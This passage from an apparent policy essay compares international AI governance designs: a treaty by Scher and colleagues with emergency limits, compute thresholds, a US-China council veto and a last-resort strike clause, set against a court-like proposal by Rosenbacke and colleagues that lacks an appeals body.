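Scher and colleagues propose much better deadlines, under which Commerce would have had to explain itself by 17 June. Their treaty would let the head of its technical body tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Commerce lacked a temporary power like this, and the automatic lapse matters more than the exact number of days. The treaty would also avoid some arguments over proof by banning training runs above a fixed amount of computing, which a laboratory can measure far more easily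 than danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, though, that computing is only a proxy for what a model can do.

The council is the weak part of the treaty. Any decision needs both the United States and China to agree, so either could block a finding against itself. It would be like giving Russia a veto over its own doping case. The same problem affects the treaty's last resort, which allows a state to sabotage or even bomb another's AI facilities if it has credible evidence of a serious violation. The council reviews such an attack afterwards, but the United States or China could block the review of its own attack. The short deadlines are meant to persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act, but a state that expected a veto would have little reason to wait.

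Only states can complain under Article XI, so neither Anthropic nor Legion could have used it. The two designs could be combined, with judges chosen and paid as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest and deadlines taken from the treaty. The combination would still lack a body to hear appeals. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a company should have a fast right of appeal against a stop, but they do not say who would hear it, and Article XI provides no appeal.
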